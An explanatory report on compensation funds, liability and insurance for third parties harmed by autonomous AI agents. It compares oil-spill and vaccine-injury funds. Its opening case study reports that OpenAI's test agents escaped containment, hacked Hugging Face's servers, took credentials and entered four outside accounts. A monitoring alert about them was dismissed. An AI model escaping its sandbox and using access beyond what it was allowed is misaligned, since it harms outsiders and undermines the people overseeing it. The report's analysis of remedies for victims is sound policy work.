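# Compensation Funds for Victims of Autonomous AI Agent Incidents

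## Who is harmed by AI agents, and why some victims go unpaid

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. It tries a step, reads the result and picks the next step, and it may do this thousands of times without anyone approving each one. The developer is the firm that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the firm or person that puts an agent based on that model to work. One company can be both, as when a developer tests its own agents.

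AI agents can harm third parties, meaning people who did not build the agent, deploy it or agree to its use. A customer who is unhappy with what an agent did can at least consult the contract, but a third party has no contract and may first learn of the agent from the damage it causes.

One possible remedy is a compensation fund, a standing pool of money that pays victims directly under its own eligibility rules. Banks and nuclear operators already pay into somewhat similar pools, and AI companies would do the same for AI incidents. Whether such a fund is worthwhile depends first on whether victims go unpaid without it.

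### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its security team found an intruder in the systems that run its live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and gone to Hugging Face's servers for the answers.

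The fullest account of the damage is OpenAI's August 26 technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and checks found its published software clean.

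Hugging Face still had considerable clean-up to do. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to separate real damage from decoys. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which passed a little of the work on to them.

Some parties further removed from the incident fared worse. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. Axios lists a customer of Modal Labs and a user of a service that OpenAI did not name among the outsiders whose systems or accounts the agents entered. These are very clear examples of third parties.

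Hugging Face's disclosure contains no cost figure. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having caused no reported damage. But damage can go unreported, and the costs of forensic work and rebuilding servers are losses whether or not anyone publishes the total.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not sue OpenAI but made two public demands, described in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to release the complete record of what the agents did, so that researchers could study it, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defenses. As of July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither. It did offer help with the investigation and a place in its program of access to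 its models for defensive security work. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) stresses that Delangue wanted computing power, not cash, and presented the break-in as a problem for the whole field. The $100 million is therefore not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss, and none of it was meant for the owners of the four accounts.

On September 29, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. The group wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to other people's computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face hack (ABC News, 2026, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI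 calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on November 16 with a suit that treats OpenAI as a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the public at large. He wants OpenAI ordered to change its practices and to surrender any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

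By early December 2026, there was no public report that OpenAI had paid Hugging Face or any of the account holders. Neither suit looks likely to lead to such payments. An injunction governs future conduct, and a court measures surrendered profits by what the defendant gained, which may be unrelated to what the victims lost. The demands Boone lists include no payment to victims.

Hugging Face has not asked the courts for anything, so its case does not show that they failed it. Later cases may be harder, because here the responsible company was rich, came forward within days, and published a report on its own mistakes. The press would also cover a demand from the chief executive of a well-known platform, but not one from the owner of a single hijacked account.

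### How a victim ends up with nothing

A victim who sues will usually have to rely on one of two standards. Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the defendant liable for harm they caused even if they took care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the common example of a tiger, whose owner is in many places liable for any injuries it causes, however secure the cage was.

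Under current US law, an AI company is probably not strictly liable for harm its agents cause, the way a tiger's owner is for harm the tiger causes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a plaintiff therefore has to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, when nobody has settled what careful practice looks like.

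To win a negligence case, the Modal Labs customer would have to show what OpenAI knew and failed to act on. The evidence looks promising. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online when they were not allowed to. The public knows this because OpenAI described it in a technical report and Axios covered it. Victims of smaller incidents get no such report. A court can force a defendant to hand over documents, but only after the victim has found a lawyer and started a case that may cost more than the loss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues for strict liability mainly because victims would need to examine design, training and safety decisions made inside a few companies.

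Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of proving fault. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. This seems right for cars because everyone agrees on what a red light means, but there is no equally settled rule for how to contain a model during a test. A break-in at a stranger's servers may be nearly as clear a sign of fault, and the LASST and California suits could help establish that.

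Hacking statutes are of limited help because the main federal one requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with no one liable. LASST therefore has to show that a human had the required state of mind, which is why its complaint alleges that OpenAI's people acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness."

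A victim also has to know whom to accuse. For five days in July, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible for the agents that had harmed it. Its disclosure left open whether they ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It found out when OpenAI, whose own security staff had noticed the activity, admitted responsibility. If the deployer had instead been one person running an open-weight model on servers rented under a false name, Hugging Face would have had the same damage and the same 17,000 log entries but no one to sue. Even a responsible developer can be slow to find out what its agents have done. Kahn notes that Anthropic told the US authorities about some of its agents' misbehavior only months afterward, when it had searched back through its logs.

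Even when a victim can name a defendant, that defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. For example, a start-up with $200,000 in the bank might have a purchasing agent that wipes the records of a supplier's supplier and causes a $3 million loss. If the victim sued and won, it would collect less than seven cents on the dollar. The start-up would also have had little reason to guard against the other $2.8 million in losses, because it was never going to pay for them.

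The largest developers can easily pay for ordinary losses, but contracts can shift liability to firms that are much less able to pay. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers use their business contracts to disclaim responsibility and pass it to smaller providers, who can do little to test or repair the underlying model. AI companies also fail. Kahn mentions in passing that the chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

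Liability insurance is the usual way to compensate victims when a defendant cannot afford to pay. But a policy may contain exclusions, which are clauses naming losses the insurer will not cover, and a narrow definition can have the same effect. Suppose a delivery company's scheduling agent breaks into a warehouse's booking system, and the warehouse wins its case. If the delivery company's policy excludes harm from software that acts without human instruction, the company must pay out of its own funds. If it has none, the warehouse bears the loss. The warehouse's own cyber policy might not help either, if it covers only attacks by a person.

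Reuters reported in August 2026 that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language to AI agents. These revisions stop short of a general retreat from the risk. The industry has not settled whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker, or who is liable when an AI system's action causes a loss. For a victim, an ambiguous policy can be nearly as bad as an exclusion, because the insurer can dispute coverage before it pays.

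Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Reuters names Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re's AiSure, whose products cover problems such as models that perform below expectations or produce false output. These are mostly problems for the firm that uses the model, and they differ from the loss suffered by an outsider with 41 compromised servers. Scale also matters, because a single incident with $1 billion in insured losses would equal about 7 percent of the global cyber insurance market, which was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

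Insurers are careful here because of two older problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, and a compensation fund would face both. Moral hazard is the weakening of care when someone else bears part of the loss. A developer with complete cover has less reason to pay for a night shift that watches its test environments. Adverse selection is the tendency of a voluntary pool to lose its safest members and keep its riskiest. Suppose ten developers want cover. Five expect losses of $1 million a year each and the other five $9 million, but the insurer cannot tell which is which, so it has to charge everyone the average, $5 million. The careful five would be paying five times their expected losses, so they leave. The price then rises to $9 million, the average among those who remain, and the careful developers have no reason to come back.

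### What US law offers now

The Trump administration holds that the law already contains most of what is needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. The administration went a little further on October 9, when its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents at once and to take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm."

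Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the task force did not specify the consequences of disobedience. A victim also cannot sue based on a task force's statement. Eastland's larger point is that the liability law the administration relies on is uncertain. Few precedents define who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the user shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

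A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz explains. This helps plaintiffs, but they must still prove negligence where negligence is the standard.

Members of Congress have proposed different changes to the liability standard. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would, according to Stanciuc's summary, hold a developer liable for not setting "reasonable limits" on what its models can do as hackers. Under that wording, victims and developers would probably still argue about fault, but over a narrower and perhaps more manageable question. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

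The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would treat AI systems more like other products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the claims that developers could face. Individuals could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case only if the developer is available and solvent, so the drafters evidently expected that some developers would be unavailable or unable to pay victims.

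The most worked-out text is a model bill for state legislatures, Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare the development and release of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Several of its provisions deal with more than proof of fault:

- Liability is joint and several along the chain of development. A victim could collect the whole sum from any one developer that contributed to the model, which helps if another has gone bankrupt.
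- A developer that releases a model's files would answer for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment in the next five years. The victim of an anonymous deployer would then need to identify only the model.
- Contracts that shift this liability from the developer to other firms would be void.

A third party like Hugging Face would have difficulty relying on the bill because it covers only "catastrophic" harm. That means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The known damage from July is far below the numerical thresholds. A firm that lost $3 million, or even $300 million, to an agent would normally have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

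Victims above the threshold would have a strong claim, but they would still have to collect on it. The bill's findings state that AI harms could be too large for any individual victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure against, but they do not address whether the developer could. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or create a compensation fund, so if damages exceeded a developer's assets and no other developer in the chain could cover the difference, victims would have to share the money available.

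## What a compensation fund is, and how it differs from insurance and lawsuits

A victim who claims from a compensation fund deals with the fund itself, not with the firm that caused the harm or with that firm's insurer. Funds otherwise differ widely, and anyone designing one has to make five choices:

- What triggers payment. A fund may pay for every covered incident, meaning an event that its rules say it will pay for, or only when the victim cannot collect from anyone else.
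- Whether victims can still sue. They may keep that right, lose it, or give it up when they accept the fund's money. The fund may also have recourse, which is the right to recover from the responsible firm what it has paid to victims.
- When the money comes in. Contributors can pay in advance or only after a loss.
- Who pays. Candidates include developers, deployers, their customers and taxpayers.
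- Where payment stops. There may be a limit per victim or per incident, and a fund cannot pay out more than it has or can borrow.

### Similar arrangements

The start-up in the earlier example has $200,000, and its purchasing agent caused a $3 million loss by wiping a stranger's records. Suppose it also has liability insurance with a limit of $1 million. The insurer covers only the start-up's legal liability, so the victim has to win its case or persuade the insurer to settle. If the victim succeeds, it collects at most $1.2 million. If the policy excludes the loss, or the start-up has stopped paying its premiums, the victim can collect at most $200,000.

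A guarantee fund pays only when the responsible firm cannot, much as deposit insurance repays the customers of a failed bank. It might give this victim the missing $2.8 million, though the victim would probably still have to show that the start-up owed the money. It would have paid Hugging Face nothing, because OpenAI is solvent.

A no-fault compensation scheme pays anyone with a covered injury, without requiring a finding that someone was to blame. A victim whose records were wiped by an agent would have to show only that the agent wiped them and how much money the victim lost as a result. Some no-fault schemes replace lawsuits, so a victim who lost $3 million and received $500,000 under the scheme's scale of payments could not sue for the other $2.5 million. Others, such as the US program for vaccine injuries, still allow some lawsuits.

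*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) points out that no-fault schemes are quick and cheap to run but usually pay only part of the loss and encourage carelessness. Recovering money from wrongdoers would discourage carelessness, but investigating who caused the harm takes time and money. The delay matters less if the fund pays the victim first.

A settlement fund is created after a particular disaster and compensates only the victims of that disaster. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund less than two weeks after the attacks, and people who claimed from it gave up the right to sue. The Gulf Coast Claims Facility followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The designers of a settlement fund already know roughly what happened and who was hurt, so the rules are easier to write. But only a very prominent disaster leads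 to a settlement fund, so nobody would create one for the start-up's victim or for the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered in July.

A state backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what the industry's money covers. It can supplement either insurance or a fund. The Price-Anderson Act contains a weak version for US nuclear accidents, in which Congress promises only to consider further payments once the industry's money runs out.

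### The US oil spill fund

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and damages, then seeks to recover the money from those responsible for the spill. Congress created it in 1986 but did not authorize raising or spending money for it until 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The National Pollution Funds Center, part of the Coast Guard, runs it.

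Most of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund's money has come from a levy on oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the levy was 5 cents a barrel from 1990, was not collected from 1995 until 2006, and then rose in steps to 9 cents, with another gap in 2019. It lapsed again on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), and Congress does not seem to have renewed it. The fund is not short of money for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in fiscal year 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, and its interest ($362 million in 2024) has lately exceeded what Congress appropriates from it.

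Refineries and importers pay the levy at the same rate per barrel, whatever the safety record of the ships and pipelines that carry their oil. A flat levy gives nobody a reason to prevent spills, so the incentive has to come from liability. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner or operator of the ship or facility is strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as acts of war, but usually only up to a limit. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* lists ways to lose that limit, including gross negligence, breach of a federal regulation and failure to report a known spill. A spiller that keeps the limit but pays more can claim the excess from the fund, which therefore protects some polluters as well as their victims.

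To claim, a victim must document the loss and show that the spill falls under the Act. The Coast Guard tells claimants that they do not need a lawyer, and the fund will not pay for one. Lost profits count even if the claimant owns none of the damaged property, so a hotel near an oiled beach could claim for canceled bookings. The list of eligible losses does not include personal injury.

Public bodies that claim for damage to natural resources must first ask the spiller to pay. They can turn to the fund if the spiller denies liability or has not settled within 90 days. If nobody knows who the spiller is, they explain why instead. A rule like this would have been useful to Hugging Face during the five days when it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and would be even more useful to a victim who never finds out.

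After paying, the fund bills the spiller but usually recovers little. The National Pollution Funds Center's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF) Annual Report FY 2002*, which covers fiscal years 2002 to 2006, puts recoveries at 16 percent of what the fund spent on clean-up and claims. That figure is old, but the Coast Guard's undated FAQ still gives recoveries of only $7 million to $14 million a year. In nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party. One such "mystery spill" in 2002, handled from Detroit, cost about $5 million. The fund also generally cannot recover costs above a spiller's liability limit, and many leaking wells and pipelines on land have no insurance or no remaining owner.

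The 16 percent recovery rate makes recourse look less effective than it is, because the fund covers the spills that nobody else has paid for. GAO's *Maritime Transportation*, a 2007 report by Congress's auditors, examined the 51 spills since 1990 that had cost more than $1 million each. Together they cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion, and the responsible parties paid roughly three quarters of that. U.S. Coast Guard officials say in *About Spill Response Funding* that they are confident cost recovery makes potential polluters more careful. The recovery rate cannot show whether they are right, because it leaves out polluters who pay for everything at the start.

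The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill. Deepwater Horizon cost BP and the other responsible companies about $67 billion, which they paid directly. The fund could have covered about 2 percent of that, so if a small operator had caused the same spill, the great majority of the losses would have gone unpaid.

In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands was not subject to the levy, although the fund still pays when that oil spills. An AI fund could easily have a similar gap if it charged only developers who sell access to their models but also paid for damage by agents built on free open-weight models. The developers who pay would then cover harm done by their non-paying competitors' models.

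### Proposals for AI

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have set up a compensation fund for AI harms, though several have been proposed. The law professor Tracy Pearl proposed a US fund for people hurt in self-driving car crashes. Erdélyi and Erdélyi summarize that proposal and build on it with "AI guarantee schemes," which would cover all kinds of AI in any country. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is specifically about AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for firms that accept audits or disclose more about their systems, and the net is no-fault compensation.

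| | Pearl | Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Haykel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Injury or death in a self-driving car crash | A loss for which a lawsuit would probably fail or cost too much | Harm in a listed category, whoever was to blame |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes, unless they accept an award | Yes, unless they accept an award | Not under a pure no-fault scheme, but yes under a hybrid |
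| When the money comes in | When a car is sold | In advance | Left open |
| Who pays | Buyers and sellers of the cars | AI companies, with riskier ones paying more | Developers |
| Where payment stops | Full compensation, but only for bodily harm | Left open | At an amount set for each category of harm |

Pearl's fund would belong to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator. Manufacturers could choose whether to join. Members would have to share data and take part in programs to improve their designs, and in return would face fewer lawsuits. The data sharing is attractive because manufacturers could learn from each other's crashes. Voluntary membership is riskier because the manufacturers with the worst safety records would have the most reason to join, since they have the most lawsuits to avoid.

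The fund would also need substantial changes to work for AI agents. It would pay only for injuries and deaths, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. A sales tax works for cars because every car has a buyer, but it would raise nothing from free downloads of open-weight models.

Courts generally hold people liable only for harm of a kind they could have foreseen, and some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody could have foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that a victim of such behavior might therefore have no case against anyone, even if the damage is clear. The guarantee scheme they propose would pay these victims.

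A foreseeability test is hard to apply because lawyers dispute what was foreseeable. If California is right that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, the victims have a stronger case against OpenAI but a weaker claim on the scheme. The scheme's staff would have to predict what a court would decide. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also accept claims when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated, which is probably the more useful rule for the owner of one hijacked account.

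The proposed scheme would make membership compulsory, to prevent adverse selection, and collect the money in advance. The money would then be available when victims need it, and firms would not receive a large bill just after a crisis. The disadvantage is that nobody knows how much the scheme will need, so it may collect too much. Its proposers considered very large AI shocks a remote possibility, so they thought it unlikely that members would ever have to pay more after a loss.

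That view was reasonable in 2020, but it is much weaker now that many products run on a few companies' models. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that the failure of a single model could affect many applications. A fund that had saved enough to pay separate claims as they came in might run out of money if thousands arrived at once. It would need a way to raise more money afterward, or a low limit on what it paid per incident.

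Haykel's net is the simplest for victims, who would need to show only that the harm happened and belongs to a category on the list. It is harder for whoever sets the contributions, because there is little claims data on AI agents and the harms they cause vary more than those from car crashes or oil spills. Haykel also warns of adverse selection in a voluntary scheme, and of moral hazard.

Haykel suggests starting with a pilot in a narrow field. A scheme for financial agents could pay for unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount, and a national incident reporting program could collect the missing data. This seems a sensible way to learn, but the pilot might not help many third parties. In Haykel's own example of an unauthorized transaction, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in February 2025. The reporter had chosen to use Operator and logged it in to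 the grocery account, so the loss did not fall on a third party.

Haykel also considers hybrids. A fund could copy the oil spill fund, paying victims when the responsible firm cannot or will not pay, then seeking repayment from that firm. Or developers could receive immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits and join a no-fault scheme. A firm that lost $3 million to a rich developer's agent could still sue for all of it under the oil model, but under the immunity model it would get whatever the scheme paid for that category of harm. Unless those payments were generous, third parties would do better under the oil model.

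### Europe and the new product liability directive

European institutions have discussed such funds for about a decade. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a compensation fund for damage by robots, alongside compulsory insurance. It suggested that manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund might have their liability limited. In 2020 an expert group advising the Commission on automated vehicles called for fair and effective ways to compensate crash victims, possibly including new insurance systems. Neither initiative led to a fund.

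The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new EU law on defective products, applies from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. However, it covers only damage suffered by natural persons (human beings), so a company like Hugging Face cannot claim under it.

The directive does not create a compensation fund. Article 8(5) appears to allow, but not require, member states to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for people who cannot recover damages from anyone liable. According to recital 11 in the text published by the Council of the European Union, compensation schemes outside the liability system, such as national health systems and insurance schemes, fall outside the directive's scope. A government that wanted an AI fund could therefore probably create one.

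Many governments have been slow to adopt even the compulsory parts of the directive. *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with Member State transposition*, a 2026 survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and another twelve that had drafts.

### Would strict liability and compulsory insurance be enough?

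Weil and colleagues instead favor strict liability for some AI harms in the United States, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and larger punitive damages, which are extra sums that courts award to punish and deter. If these reforms worked well, there would be little need for a fund.

The start-up in the earlier example would need a policy with a limit of, say, $5 million before it could deploy its purchasing agent. When the agent wiped the records, the victim would have to prove only that the agent did it, and the insurer would pay the full $3 million. Insurers would also charge more for badly tested agents, which would give the start-up a reason to test its own. None of this would require a levy or a new government office. This is a very good argument against a fund when the deployer is known and insured.

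But some deployers will be neither identifiable nor insured. Someone who runs an agent on servers rented under a false name is not going to buy a policy for it. Governments that made financial cover compulsory for cars and oil spills still saw a need for a fund. EU law requires car insurance, but it also requires each member state to have a body that pays the victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles. In Germany, insurers contribute to that body according to the number and type of vehicles they cover. The United States requires those responsible for ships over 300 gross tons to prove that they can pay up to their liability limits, but it also has an oil spill fund.

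Weil and colleagues acknowledge that people who misuse AI, such as a terrorist group that uses it to build a weapon, may be judgment-proof. The victims might recover damages if the law also held the developer liable for misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model may be a small firm, or one in a country whose courts would not enforce the judgment.

The worst AI disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than anyone can insure. If an agent caused $1 million of damage in an incident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the risk of that larger loss. That would give the developer a reason to fix the problem while the company was still solvent. But punitive damages for a near miss do not set money aside for the victims of a later disaster.

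An industry fund with the oil spill fund's limit of $1.5 billion would cover less than 1 percent of a $200 billion loss, so only a government could pay for most of it. A fund is better suited to losses of a few thousand or a few million dollars where the person responsible is unknown, uninsured or bankrupt. If deployers had to carry insurance, a fund for the remaining victims could be fairly small. Its size would depend on how many agent incidents nobody can trace. The Coast Guard estimates that nearly half of oil spills are untraceable, but there does not seem to be a similar figure for AI agents.

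## Paying victims without proof of fault

A fund that covers incidents involving unidentified deployers cannot reasonably require proof that the deployer was careless, because nobody can establish whether an unknown person tested an agent properly. A no-fault scheme avoids this problem by making eligibility depend on whether the injury is covered and whether the covered activity caused it.

A no-fault fund can still reject most claimants over what caused their injuries. Two US programs pay for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. One has paid about half of the claims it has decided, while the other has found about 2 percent of its decided claims eligible.

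### The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program

In the late 1970s and 1980s, a surge of lawsuits over vaccine injuries led some manufacturers to leave the US market and others to raise their prices. In response, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986 to keep manufacturers in business and give injured people an easier route to payment, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research group KFF.

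A tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine funds the program. The rate is flat, like the levy on oil, so it does not reward safer products. A vaccine is covered only after Congress taxes it. This rule prevents a funding gap like the one oil sands created in the oil spill fund, but people injured by an untaxed vaccine get nothing from the program. An AI fund with the same rule would not compensate victims of any open-weight model whose developer had not contributed.

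The VICP is well funded. Its trust fund held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, and in that fiscal year it took in more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case. The injury must have lasted more than six months, required both hospitalization and surgery, or caused death.

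The petitioner can prove causation in two ways. The easier way is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, a regulation that pairs each vaccine with particular injuries and time limits. For the seasonal flu vaccine, eCFR's *Vaccine injury table* (2026) lists a severe allergic reaction within 4 hours, a shoulder injury within 48 hours, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, between 3 and 42 days later. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. To win, the government must then prove that something unrelated to the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury.

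The table's definitions are strict. A shoulder injury counts only if the pain and stiffness are limited to the shoulder that received the injection, the petitioner had no earlier trouble with that shoulder that would explain the symptoms, and no other condition accounts for them.

If the injury is not listed in the table, or began too early or too late to qualify, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) lists three things the courts look for: a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in this particular patient, and suitable timing. Petitioners usually need medical records, and often expert witnesses, to prove this.

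A successful petitioner receives medical expenses, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The total has no cap, but the payment for a death is fixed at $250,000. Congress has not raised these figures since the program began in 1988, and inflation has more than halved their value. The program also pays reasonable legal fees, even for petitioners who lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not charge their clients anything extra.

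In return, victims lose much of their freedom to sue. They generally cannot bring a claim for more than $1,000 against a manufacturer, or against whoever gave the injection, until they have gone through the program. They can leave without a decision if the special master has not ruled within 240 days. After a final judgment, they have 90 days to accept the award or reject it and sue. If they accept or do not respond, they give up the right to sue. If they go to court, they generally cannot recover for unavoidable side effects.

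By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Of the 26,670 it had decided, the program paid 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which helps run the program. Total payments, including legal fees, come to about $5.6 billion. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the program has paid about two for every million vaccine doses distributed.

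The success rate averages 50 percent but has risen sharply. KFF calculates that the program paid 28 percent of the petitions it decided in fiscal years 2006 to 2015 and 77 percent in the following ten years. One likely reason is that the government added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017.

### Causation remains in dispute

Most successful petitions end in settlements, in which the government pays without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury. Of the 11,050 paid petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 59 percent were settled, the government conceded 36 percent, and special masters or judges decided 5 percent in the petitioner's favor. The pattern has not changed much recently. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counted 1,452 paid petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, of which the government had conceded 592, or 41 percent.

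These arguments are expensive. In fiscal year 2025 the program paid $143 million to petitioners and $64 million for their legal fees and costs, so legal work took 31 cents of every dollar paid. That excludes the cost of the government's lawyers and medical reviewers. Over the life of the program, the share is 11 cents. It has risen partly because average awards have fallen as milder injuries have been added to the table, while even a claim for a minor shoulder injury still needs a lawyer.

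A single mistaken belief about causation can also overwhelm a fund with claims. Petitions to the US vaccine injury compensation program rose from 215 in fiscal year 2001 to 2,592 in 2003, mainly because of reports, later found to be false, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism. The program examined the main theories in a single proceeding and found no credible evidence for them. It then cleared the backlog, which produced most of its 4,342 dismissals in 2011 and 2012. An AI fund would need a similar procedure if, for example, thousands of firms blamed lost data on the same update to a popular model.

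The US health secretary controls the table of covered vaccine injuries. In January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule that would have removed shoulder injuries, but later rescinded it. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants the program to cover more conditions, including autism, and some advocates linked to him want to add as many as 300. Critics warn that adding a condition as common as autism could bankrupt the fund. In October 2026, Kennedy also began an effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, described in The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The secretary must consult experts and the public before changing the table, and opponents can challenge a change in court. An AI fund should have at least these protections, because developers would lobby to remove entries and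 victims' groups would lobby to add them.

### The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program

People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them have to use a different program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which Congress created in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and equipment used in public health emergencies. The CICP also doesn't require proof of fault, but it is much less generous in almost every other way.

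The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program has no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, although eCFR's *Covered Countermeasures Injury Tables* covers pandemic flu vaccines. Without a table, claimants must show that the vaccine directly caused a serious injury, using "compelling, reliable, [and] valid" medical and scientific evidence. They must file within one year of vaccination, whereas the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) allows three years from the first symptom. Government staff decide the claims, and courts cannot review their decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) reports that the program does not pay legal fees or compensate for pain and suffering, and usually limits payments for lost earnings to $50,000 a year. Its standard death benefit was $448,575 in fiscal year 2025, higher than the VICP's.

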